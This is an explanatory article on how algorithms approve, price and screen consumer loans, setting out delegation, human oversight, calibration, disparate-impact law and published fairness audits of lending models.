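# Algorithms That Decide on Loans, Homes and Dates, and Whether the Humans in Charge Still Decide

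## What it means to let an algorithm decide

Algorithmic decision-making means using a computer procedure to decide, or help decide, what happens to a person. Lenders use it to approve loans and set interest rates, landlords use it to screen tenants, and dating apps use it to choose which profiles a user sees. A person or an institution usually keeps the formal power to decide. The bank signs the loan contract, the landlord signs the lease, and two people choose whether to meet. How much control this gives them depends on how people set up the software and use its output.

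*Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), a French-language text, uses "decision" broadly to mean any result a program produces. In this sense, a spam filter makes decisions without human review. When a bank employee grants or refuses credit after reading a score from an AI system, the decision is only partly automated.

Lending has moved a long way along that line. In the United States of the 1970s, a loan officer typically met the borrower at a bank and decided whether to lend and at what rate. Many people saw this discretion as a source of discrimination, according to Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. Lenders then replaced part of the officer's judgment with statistical scores, which compared an applicant with similar past borrowers. Over the last twenty years online lenders, followed by traditional banks, have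 gone further with machine learning, software that uses past loans to find which combinations of facts predict repayment, often from thousands of inputs. At the lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited, software approves and prices every personal loan with no human intervention.

### One application, from data to outcome

Suppose a woman asks an online lender for $10,000 over three years. The lender gathers her application and her record from a credit bureau, a company that tracks people's borrowing. A model turns this information into a score, a number assigned to a person. Here the score is the estimated chance that she will default, or fail to repay as agreed. The lender has set its cut-off, the score at which the outcome changes, at 10%. Her score is 8%, so the lender approves the loan and charges an interest rate that matches the risk. If her score had been 11%, the lender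 would have refused her.

Nobody read her file, but people had already made several choices that settled her case. Somebody chose the goal, which is what the model should predict. The goal could be to predict default, but the lender in the audit by Coots and colleagues uses the share of the loan it expects to lose, which depends on when a borrower stops paying and how much the lender then recovers. A borrower who misses only the last payment may count as a default under the first goal and as a very small loss under the second.

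Somebody also chose which past loans the model learns from and which facts about an applicant it may use. US lenders leave out protected characteristics, which are traits such as race or sex that the law forbids them to use against an applicant. The data also has a gap that no lender can easily close, because the people a lender refused never got the chance to repay or default.

The cut-off is a business choice. If a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000, then lending to someone with default probability *p* earns an average of 1,000(1 − *p*) − 9,000*p* dollars, which is zero at *p* = 0.10. A lender that wants to grow quickly might accept some losses and set the cut-off at 12%, while a cautious one might set it at 7%. Different people would get loans under each cut-off, even with the same model and applicants.

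Finally, the lender chooses whether to allow exceptions. It may send applicants with very short credit records to an officer, or let the officer approve someone at 11%. That approval would be an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. So a lender can truthfully say that no human reviewed this woman's application, even though a handful of employees decided in advance how to treat applications like hers.

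### Degrees of delegation

Delegation here means giving a system the power to decide an outcome, or to narrow the options so far that little is left to decide. It comes in degrees, and a useful way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person in charge does nothing.

| Degree | What happens to a loan application | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | An officer reads the score beside the payslips and decides | No decision |
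| The system recommends | The screen shows "refuse", and the officer confirms or overrides | No decision |
| The system decides unless someone objects | The refusal goes out, and an officer can reverse it | The refusal stands |
| The system decides alone | The refusal goes out, and nobody can reverse it | The refusal stands |

Informing and recommending are harder to tell apart in practice than in a table. An officer who sees a score of 11% and knows that the cut-off is 10% has received a recommendation, even if it isn't labelled as one on the screen.

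Papers on oversight define their labels for these arrangements differently, so an applicant learns rather little from a company's promise of "a human in the loop". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) classes automated credit decisions as "human-on-the-loop" if humans can override them afterwards, and as "human-out-of-the-loop" otherwise. In *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), the on-the-loop example is a nurse who compares a model's output for one patient with her own judgment and overrules the model. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, would more naturally call her "in the loop", which they use for active involvement in the decision. They keep "on the loop" for someone who monitors a system and steps in when something looks wrong, and add "human-in-command" for people who hold ultimate authority over the system.

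Some systems never approve or refuse anyone but still limit whom a person can choose. Suppose a dating app shows a user 20 profiles out of 5,000 nearby. Those 20 are her choice set, meaning the options she is shown. She can turn down all of them, but she can't say yes to any of the other 4,980, and she doesn't know who they are. Software that passes a landlord five applications out of sixty has much the same effect. This case doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because the person decides freely within the set but has no choice outside it.

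### A test for figureheads

A figurehead is a person who has formal authority over a decision but whose judgment makes little or no difference to it. The test is whether outcomes would differ if the person were gone or replaced by someone who always agrees with the system. If a loan officer handles 1,000 recommendations a year and overrides four, an always-agreeing substitute would change only those four outcomes, or 0.4%, so the software is deciding.

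A low override count is not quite proof, though. An officer who checks every file carefully will also agree 996 times if the software made only four mistakes that year, and she would make a big difference in a year when it made 200. A fairer test would be to slip some recommendations known to be wrong into her pile and count how many she catches. An officer who overrides 200 cases on a whim would also pass the original test easily, because it measures whether a person makes a difference, not whether she improves the decisions.

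Removing someone and replacing them with a yes-man can also give different answers. If the team that builds the model knows that a strict officer will read its refusals, it may tune the model to avoid embarrassing ones, and her presence then changes outcomes without a single override. And the answer depends on which decision one asks about. The risk manager who moves the cut-off from 10% to 7% may never see an applicant, yet she changes the result for thousands of them, while the officer who signs each letter may change nothing. (The same question applies to boards and political leaders.)

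There is reason to expect many reviewers to do badly on the test. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* warns that a computer's recommendation can look rational and infallible, so that people follow it blindly, and it concludes that full and partial automation carry largely similar risks of discrimination. Following a system's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that reviewers may also have limited room to override the software in practice, even where organisations praise human intervention. These are warnings, and how often reviewers actually depart from the software has to be measured.

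### Authority, influence and responsibility

Formal authority is the recognised power to make a decision. Influence is how much someone or something actually changes the outcome. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome by explaining it, correcting it or paying for the harm. Different parties can hold each of these, as a German credit dispute shows.

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with scores on consumers. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a woman known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied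 information and that its customers made the decisions.

On that account, the lender had all the authority. The German court that referred the case to Luxembourg doubted this, because it thought the score normally determines whether and how the lender will deal with the person. It also saw a gap in responsibility, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a result it had not formally decided, and the lender lacked the information to explain it.

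The CJEU agreed with that view. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Producing the score therefore itself counts as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, from an association of privacy professionals, calls the premise questionable because scoring agencies' contracts typically insist that lenders should not decide on the score alone. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so the factual basis is open to challenge. But the figurehead test depends on how much influence the score has, and a contract clause is evidence only of who has authority. A bank can promise to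 weigh other factors and still refuse nearly everyone below the line, which could be checked in its lending records. The finding also covers only low scores, and a bank that turns away many applicants with good scores for its own reasons is still making some of the decisions itself.

People can also be held responsible for outcomes they had little influence over. Kandikatla and Radeljić report a concern from medicine about a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and even patients take the blame for failures that began in opaque software.

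### Calibration, disparate treatment and disparate impact

A model is calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. If it gives 1,000 people a score of 10% and about 100 of them default, it is calibrated at that score. The 10% cut-off worked out above makes sense only if this holds. But calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If a tenth of all applicants default, a model that gives every applicant 10% is calibrated, but it can't distinguish riskier applicants from safer ones.

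A model can also be right overall but wrong for each group. Suppose the 1,000 people are 500 women and 500 men, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men default. The total is still 100, but the true rate is 8% for women and 12% for men. The score overstates the women's risk, so the lender refuses some women just above the cut-off whose real risk is below it. Coots and colleagues found similar errors when they rebuilt a lender's model, which slightly overestimated women's risk and underestimated that of Black borrowers.

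Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. If a man and a woman both score 9%, and the lender applies a cut-off of 10% to men and 8% to women, it approves him and refuses her because of her sex. Good motives don't excuse this. The obvious way to fix the miscalibrated model is to add each applicant's sex as an input, so that it predicts 8% for the women and 12% for the men. Coots and colleagues tried this with race and gender together, and the predictions then lined up with actual defaults for every group, but they point out that a US lender could not legally do it.

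Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the protected characteristic. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who has changed address in the past two years. If 80 of 100 white applicants pass and 50 of 100 Black applicants pass, the Black pass rate is 62.5% of the white one. This ratio alone doesn't establish discrimination, since the groups may differ in creditworthiness. That depends on whether the lender can justify the rule. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes the test that the US housing department, HUD, adopted in 2013. The complainant must first prove the effect. The defendant must then prove that the rule is necessary for a legitimate interest, which here would mean showing that recent movers default more often. Even then, the complainant can win by identifying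 a less harmful rule that serves the same interest, such as a check of past rent payments that 80 white and 72 Black applicants would pass.

Whether US credit law still forbids disparate impact is now in dispute. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The regulation had referred to the test since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the change. The change's effective date is July 21, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

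The legal dispute is about the Act's wording. The CFPB points out that the Act never mentions disparate impact. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit reply that it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and that the Supreme Court read the same phrase as covering effects in employment law (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*). *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (WTOP News, 2026) covered that suit, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced another on October 29.

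The new rule still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected trait, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that trait. The rule seems not to cover a machine-learning model that learns to use such a proxy without anyone intending it, which is the case people worry about most with these models.

The change leaves some protections against discrimination in place. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its regulations on these claims, which would leave the question to the courts. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules.

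### Why delegate at all

There are serious arguments for delegating decisions to software, which can score an application in seconds at little cost and gives the same answer to the same file every time. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) adds that systematic treatment tends to look easier to justify rationally than a human decision. Delegation can also keep a loan officer's dislike of an applicant's accent out of the decision, which is the problem Congress wrote fair lending law to address. Human review takes time, and a reviewer who always agrees with the software takes as long as one who catches errors.

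An algorithm can reduce personal prejudice and still be biased, as the miscalibrated model shows. Consistency also has a drawback when many institutions delegate decisions to the same system, which *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* describes as already happening. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly refuse only one good applicant in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same score and cut-off, they will all refuse the same people, so the figure rises to 100 in 1,000.

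## How a lender's model approves and prices a loan

An unsecured personal loan gives the lender no house or car to take if the borrower stops paying, so the lender relies heavily on predicting whether the borrower will repay. Before any credit model runs, software checks the identity of the woman applying online for $10,000 by comparing her name, birth date and address with the credit bureau's record. It also looks for signs of fraud, such as a bank account that has appeared that week on applications under several names. A mismatch can stop her application at this point, even if she has only moved house and would have been an excellent borrower.

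The credit model then needs facts about her, many of which come from the credit bureau. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype model that uses 18 facts about a loan and its borrower, including recent late payments, the share of available credit already used, the number of recent credit applications, and debt relative to income. If she agrees, the lender can also read her bank account to see when her pay arrives and how often the balance runs out. Her score then determines whether she gets an offer and at what interest rate, though she can turn it down.

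### How the model learns

Tiwari used 1,345,310 past loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, to train and test the model. About 20% of them had ended in default. Tiwari removed the amount of each borrower's last payment from the data because it would have predicted default very well, but no lender knows it in advance. Tiwari trained the model on loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018, because a real lender can only learn from earlier loans.

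The older kind of model is the logistic scorecard, which adds up weighted facts:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the default risk, each *x* is a fact about the applicant, and each *b* is a weight learned from past loans. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of default. If a late payment doubles the odds, a 10% risk (odds of 1 to 9) rises to about 18% (odds of 2 to 9). Scorecard builders usually sort each fact into bins, such as "no late payments" and "one late payment", and give each bin a fixed number of points. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes one scorecard whose bins come partly from software and another that people build by hand. Both scorecards leave out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons.

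Many newer lenders use boosted trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant's income is below $40,000 or her credit card is nearly full, and each path ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the results. The model can then learn that a nearly full card matters a lot for someone with a short credit record and hardly at all for someone with a long one. A scorecard would miss that unless its builder had thought to include the combination.

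The gain in accuracy is modest. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing scores 0.5. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) tested several models on 2,000 credit-card customers and got 0.73 from logistic regression and 0.79 from a boosted model. Tiwari's boosted trees scored only 0.71 on the LendingClub loans. Much of that difference probably comes from the data, since a card company has already seen months of its customers' payments.

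A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Tiwari gave defaulters extra weight in training because they were the minority, which tends to push predicted risks up. The raw predictions differed from observed default rates by about 29 percentage points on average. Tiwari then rescaled them against known outcomes and cut the gap to about 6 points, which is still enough to turn a profitable loan into a losing one.

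### Applicants who never got a loan

Nobody can observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and they can far outnumber the borrowers a lender approves. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans that LendingClub issued in 2012, when the company rejected 337,277 applications, or 86% of the total. The approved borrowers don't represent the refused applicants well, because the lender chose them for looking safer.

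Good evidence on the size of this distortion is rare because measuring it requires a lender to approve people it would normally refuse. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of this group fell at least three months behind, against 39% of the borrowers Monedo had chosen in the usual way. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, then roughly 78% of the people it refused would have fallen behind and 22% would have repaid.

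Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and using those estimates to correct the model. The crudest method counts them all as defaulters. On Monedo's data this cut the AUC from 0.80 to 0.67, which is unsurprising if a fifth of the refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues had more success labeling only those refused applicants whose outcome looked fairly clear and who were not too different from accepted borrowers. This raised the AUC to 0.82 and lowered the share of bad loans among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. The researchers describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

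They gained more by changing how a lender tests its model. When they tested on accepted borrowers alone, their estimate of the AUC was typically off by 0.12. When they added rejected applicants to the test, with outcomes drawn at random according to each person's estimated risk, the error fell to 0.01.

Missing data can be harder to correct for when a loan officer's judgment decided who got a loan. Suppose 100 people apply with almost no credit record, and 30 of them would default. A loan officer talks to each of them and approves the 40 who seem most reliable, of whom 4 default. The files don't record what the officer noticed, so a model trained on them estimates a 10% default risk for people with almost no record. If the lender then replaces the officer with the model, the model would approve all 100, and 30 would default.

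Statisticians have a possible remedy for this, but it requires a fact that predicts repayment and had no separate influence on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger application and found no usable fact of this kind in either. This problem is likely to be common, because a lender trying to pick good borrowers has every reason to use whatever predicts repayment.

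### Where the cut-off comes from

Suppose a lender lends one dollar for one year. Its expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pL* − *c*

where *p* is the default risk, *r* the interest rate, *L* the share of the loan lost on default and *c* the cost of funding, which is what the lender itself pays for the money. With *r* = 15%, *L* = 60% and *c* = 5%, this simplifies to 0.10 − 0.75*p*. Profit is zero when *p* = 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%. A $10,000 loan earns an average of $250 at a risk of 10% and loses $125 at a risk of 15%.

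The formula assumes that the borrower either repays everything with interest at the end of the year or pays no interest at all. It also assumes that the lender has no staff or advertising costs and that the model's risks are correct. Small changes in these assumptions can determine whether an applicant is approved. Kozodoi and colleagues, for example, apply the lost share to the principal plus the interest in their profit calculation. With the same 5% funding cost added, their version gives a higher break-even risk of 14.5%. Both formulas are reasonable, but an applicant with a 14% risk would be worth accepting only under theirs.

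Once the formula is settled, the lender still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose 400 people each want $10,000 at 15% interest, and they fall into four groups of 100 with risks of 5%, 10%, 12% and 15%.

| Highest risk accepted | Loans | Total profit | Profit per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | $87,500 | $4.38 |
| 13.3% | 300 | $97,500 | $3.25 |
| 15% | 400 | $85,000 | $2.13 |

A lender with only $2 million to lend should stop at 10%. A lender that can raise unlimited money makes the most at 13.3%, and one that wants to grow might go to 15%, hoping that some of these customers come back for bigger loans.

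### Setting the interest rate

The lender could use risk-based pricing and charge the applicant with a 15% risk a higher interest rate instead of refusing her. Setting the profit to zero and solving for the interest rate gives *r* = (*c* + *pL*) / (1 − *p*), which is 8.4% for someone with a 5% risk and 16.5% for someone with a 15% risk.

The lender that Coots and colleagues audited does a more detailed version of this. The share of the loan it expects to lose, which its model predicts, is called the cumulative loss rate:

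(1 / *P*₀) Σₜ *f*(*t*) · (*P*ₜ − *R*ₜ)

*P*₀ is the original loan, *f*(*t*) is the chance of default in period *t*, *P*ₜ is the principal still unpaid then, and *R*ₜ is what the lender expects to recover after a default. A borrower who repays a $10,000 loan in three equal yearly steps owes $10,000 in the first year, $6,667 in the second and $3,333 in the third. If the chance of default is 4% in each year and the lender recovers nothing, the expected loss is 0.04 × ($10,000 + $6,667 + $3,333) = $800, or 8% of the loan. If the whole 12% chance of default fell in the last year, the expected loss would be only 4% of the loan.

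The lender then looks up a target return, which rises with the loss rate. With invented target profits of 2% for the borrower with a 5% risk and 4% for the one with a 15% risk, the one-year formula would give interest rates of 10.5% and 21.2%. The riskier borrower pays for her higher expected losses plus a premium, as a risk-averse lender would require. The 79,251 loans in the audit's main sample, all from 2019, had an average annual percentage rate of 19.6%.

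The formula treats *p* as fixed when *r* rises, but a higher rate means higher monthly payments, which can themselves push a borrower into default. A higher rate also changes who accepts the loan. Among applicants to the same platform between 2021 and 2023, only 14.7% of those approved took the offer, and Coots and colleagues note that lower-risk borrowers often leave or shop around for better terms. A lender that raises its rates may therefore be left with customers who are riskier than its original applicants.

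### What alternative data add

Some people have "thin files", meaning they have borrowed too little for the bureau's record to be very informative. A scorecard built on bureau data can't distinguish between them. Alternative data can help a lender do so. It comes from outside the bureau's record and includes bank statements, online behaviour and the text of customer-service calls. Monedo recorded 2,409 facts about each application.

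It is harder to show that such data predict repayment among people lenders used to refuse. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) models applicants in East Africa, but its main dataset has no record of defaults, so the model predicts whether someone has a bank account. That prediction could help a lender choose whom to consider, but it is only indirect evidence about who repays.

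*AI-BAAM* (2025) uses bank statements to score small businesses in Malaysia. It applies its model to 264 rejected applicants, finds none in the low-risk category, and concludes that the rejections reflected credit risk. I would be more cautious, because nobody lent to these applicants and so we can't check whether they would have repaid. A model trained on the lender's past approvals may also just reproduce the lender's judgments.

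### What language models do in credit files

*Long Text to Predictive Features* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented use of a language model in this process. The model writes small programs that turn a long text, such as a call transcript, into a number. The system tests each addition to a program on past cases and keeps it only if predictions improve. The finished programs process new applications without the language model, and staff can read the code.

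After the programs were launched in five financial risk-control applications, they separated good customers from bad slightly better than hand-written rules did in all 15 monthly comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 1.56 percentage points on a standard measure. These are the developers' own figures, and one of the two lead authors works at Qfin Holdings, a company in Beijing.

Agents, in which a language model carries out several steps with software tools, have also reached lending. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, report that firms have begun using them to assist mortgage loan officers. The evidence for personal loans comes from prototypes and tests:

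- Tiwari's CredWise looks up lending policy, queries loan data and explains a score, and leaves the decision to a human reviewer. It sent 43 of 45 test requests down the right path.
- *LendNova* (2026) feeds raw credit-bureau text to a language model, so that nobody has to turn the file into separate facts first.
- *AgentFairBench* (2026) asks agents to approve or refuse invented applications and pick one of five interest-rate tiers, in order to test them for discrimination.

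Akhtyamov (2026) writes in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* that underwriting is moving towards teams of specialised agents, but the paper's experiment is a simulation with no language model. None of these papers documents a lender whose language model approves or refuses personal loans by itself.

Lenders also have a practical reason to hesitate to use language models. Datta and Prahallad showed a language model 12 past customers and asked it to judge 2,000 others. Its AUC was 0.72, slightly below that of plain logistic regression. It caught 47% of defaulters and flagged 20% of customers, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 37% and flagged 12%. A lender could catch more defaulters with the forest by lowering its cut-off. Giving the language model the forest's score raised its AUC to 0.78, about what the forest achieves alone. The study tested only one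 language model on one dataset of numbers, and a model that could also read useful text might do better.

According to Akhtyamov, the model risk guidance that US regulators revised on April 17, 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore covers a bank's boosted-tree model but not an AI agent that uses the same credit file, although fair lending law applies to decisions made with either.

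### Where the system goes wrong

Suppose the bureau has put a stranger's late payment in the file of the woman whose risk is 8%. If this doubles the model's estimate of her odds of default, her score rises to 15%, and a lender with a cut-off of 13.3% refuses her. The model has worked as its builders intended, but the lender has given up an expected profit of $400 on her loan and has no way to notice this unless she disputes the record.

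A recession can raise every borrower's risk at once. If a group's risk of default rises from 10% to 15%, the model may still rank those borrowers correctly, but the average $10,000 loan to them goes from earning $250 to losing $125. The lender finds out only when people start missing payments, and by then it has made many more such loans. Default rates in Tiwari's data were 19.7% for 2007–2016, 23.1% for 2017 and 15.8% for 2018. The economy probably doesn't fully explain these differences, because Tiwari kept only loans that had been repaid or written off, and many loans from 2018 had not yet reached either point.

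Removing a sensitive fact from a model doesn't remove the information if other facts carry it. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) removes both income and the interest rate from a default model, because the rate reflects an earlier judgment of risk that is strongly correlated with income. CredWise uses the interest rate as an input, so some of its accuracy may come from LendingClub's own earlier assessment of the borrower. Protected characteristics can also enter a model through other facts. In a segregated American city, a model can infer a good deal about an applicant's race from their postcode, and a model with thousands of inputs can make similar inferences by combining facts that look harmless one by one.

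Past refusals also affect later models. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which the lender publishes a model, people apply, and the lender accepts those who pass the cut-off and sees outcomes only for them. Applicants may also change their behaviour in response to the model, for example by paying down a credit card before they apply. If the lender wrongly refuses everyone who has recently changed jobs, it collects no repayment data on them that could reveal the mistake, and the next model repeats it.

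Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining. The share of bad loans among accepted applicants averaged about 6 percentage points higher than with a model trained on every applicant's outcome, and their correction removed only about a quarter of that increase. Testing on accepted borrowers alone gave an estimated bad-loan rate of 1.4%, when the true rate on new applications was 21%.

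This limits what the people in charge can learn from their own results. A monthly review of the loan book shows them which loans went bad, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender can get some of that information by approving a few applicants at random, as Monedo did. In the one-year example, lending $10,000 to someone with a 20% risk loses $500 on average, so 100 such test loans would cost about $50,000.

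## What audits of automated consumer lending have found

Outsiders can rarely examine a lender's model, so they usually judge its fairness by its results. They can look at who got a loan, which borrowers failed to repay, and how much the lender earned from each group. These three tests for unfair lending can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same loans.

### How the tests work and how they mislead

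Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a lender whose scores are exactly right. The lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, whatever their group.

| Default risk | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 100 | Approved |
| 5% | 200 | 200 | Approved |
| 8% | 100 | 300 | Approved |
| 15% | 200 | 400 | Refused |

The lender in this example applies one cut-off to accurate scores, so it isn't biased for or against B, but it looks biased on both tests. The approval-ratio test compares the share of each group that gets a loan. The lender approves 80% of A and 60% of B, a ratio of 75%, so it looks biased against B. The default-rate test compares how often approved borrowers default. In A, 28 of 800 borrowers default (3.5%), and in B, 36 of 600 do (6%), so the lender seems to have accepted riskier people from B and looks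 biased in their favour.

The problem with default rates is called inframarginality. A cut-off determines the risk of the marginal borrowers, the riskiest people who still get a loan. Their risk is 8% in both groups. The default rate is an average over everyone who gets a loan, and it is lower in Group A because half of that group's applicants have a risk of only 2%.

The same test can miss discrimination. Suppose the lender keeps the 10% cut-off for A but uses 6% for B. It now refuses 300 people from B who are as risky as 100 people it accepts from A. B's default rate falls to 12 in 300, or 4%, which is still above A's 3.5%. An auditor who looked only at default rates would wrongly conclude that the lender was favouring B.

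Coots and colleagues explain why restricting the approval-ratio test to applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit records doesn't work well for a machine-learning lender. If the auditor leaves out some of the model's inputs, a real difference in risk can look like bias, or hide it. If the auditor adjusts for every input, race will make no difference to the result, because the model never used race, even if it badly misjudged one group's risk.

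The profit test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, avoids some of these problems. A lender that estimates risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, so it should earn roughly the same return on each group. If it keeps earning more on one group's loans, it has probably charged that group too much for its risk. In the earlier example, everyone gets a 10% score, but women default 8% of the time and men 12%. The lender charges everyone 12.2% interest, the rate at which it would break even under the previous section's one-year pricing formula if the score were right. On average, it earns $144 on each $10,000 it lends to women and loses $144 on each $10,000 it lends to men.

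Comparing profits on loans to different groups can also mislead. Many lenders want a higher return on riskier loans, so loans to a riskier group can be more profitable even when the scores contain no error. The test also ignores everyone the lender refused, so a lender could discard every tenth application from a minority group, price the remaining loans perfectly, and still pass the test.

### The audit of an online lender

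Coots and colleagues ran the profit test on their 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. They had every input to the platform's risk model and each borrower's monthly repayments, data that researchers and regulators rarely get.

The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate implied by the lender's cash flows. If a lender pays out $10,000 and receives $3,880 at the end of each of the next three years, its return is 8%. They added up each group's payments month by month, counting nothing from defaulters after they stopped paying, and calculated one return for the whole group.

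Lenders are not allowed to collect borrowers' race for this kind of loan, so the platform estimated race from surname and address, and gender from first name. A borrower with an estimated 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black borrower in the totals.

| Group | Default rate | Average yearly cost of the loan (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
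| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid about as much as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often. Women paid almost the same as men although they defaulted less often. The difference of 0.8 percentage points between men and women comes to about $120 on a $10,000 loan whose balance falls steadily to zero over three years.

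The researchers considered several explanations for the lender's lower returns from Black borrowers and men. Lower risk did not explain them, because the lender lost a larger share of its money on these groups than on most others, and its profit targets for them were among the highest. The researchers also checked whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. They estimated the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found the same gaps.

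Miscalibration was the explanation that held up. The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a boosted-tree model on the same inputs. The model predicted too few defaults for Black borrowers and slightly too many for women, but its predictions matched actual defaults for the other groups. Because a rebuilt model might differ from the real one, the researchers also looked at the interest rates the lender had charged. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. This suggests that the lender's own score had the same errors.

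Nobody knows exactly why. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that people differ in whether friends or relatives can help them through a bad month, which credit files don't record.

Adding race and gender to the model fixed the group errors but barely improved its ranking of borrowers, raising the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A lender that evaluated its model by AUC alone would probably not notice that the model was misjudging two large groups of customers.

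The correction, which US law forbids, would also have changed who got loans and at what rates. In the simulation, approvals fell by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. They rose by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for the other racial groups. Average interest rates rose by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stayed about the same for everyone else.

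The audit covers only loan prices on one platform, so it can't show whether the lender wrongly refused people. Its estimates of race and gender contain errors that tend to blur the differences between groups, and the real gaps may be larger. Borrowers also repaid these loans during the pandemic, when job losses and relief payments affected some groups more than others. Part of the gap could therefore come from events that no model could have predicted in 2019.

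### Errors in the credit scores themselves

The audit recommends replications in other credit markets. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on the audit's result on race. It links credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Most of them had reported their own race, so the researchers didn't have to guess it from names.

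They tested VantageScore 4.0, a widely used credit score that runs from 300 to 850. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a bill or debt in the next four years, against 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people. The score therefore understated the risk that Black people would fall behind, as the platform's model did. At the same score, 54% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth fell behind, against 43% of those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

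These figures don't directly measure loan losses, because many of the missed payments were on phone, electricity and other household bills. Someone who ignores a disputed phone bill may still repay a loan.

The company behind VantageScore reported in 2022 that the score showed no racial bias, but it had used the racial make-up of ZIP codes (US postcodes) in place of each person's race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that it came mainly from using ZIP codes. Comparing places can hide part of the gap between people. Suppose everyone in two neighbourhoods has a score of 650, and one neighbourhood is 70% Black and 30% White while the other is the reverse. At the rates above, 56.8% of people in the first neighbourhood and 51.2% in the second would fall behind, so the 14-point gap between Black and White people would appear as a gap of less than 6 points between the neighbourhoods.

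A score can also be right on average for a group but a poor guide to the risk of individuals in it. Suppose 50 applicants have a default risk of 4% and another 50 have a risk of 20%. With good data, a lender that refuses anyone above 10% approves the first 50. If all 100 have thin credit files, the model may give each of them a score of 12%. This score is calibrated, because 12% is the group's average risk, but the lender refuses everyone, including the 50 it would have approved with good data.

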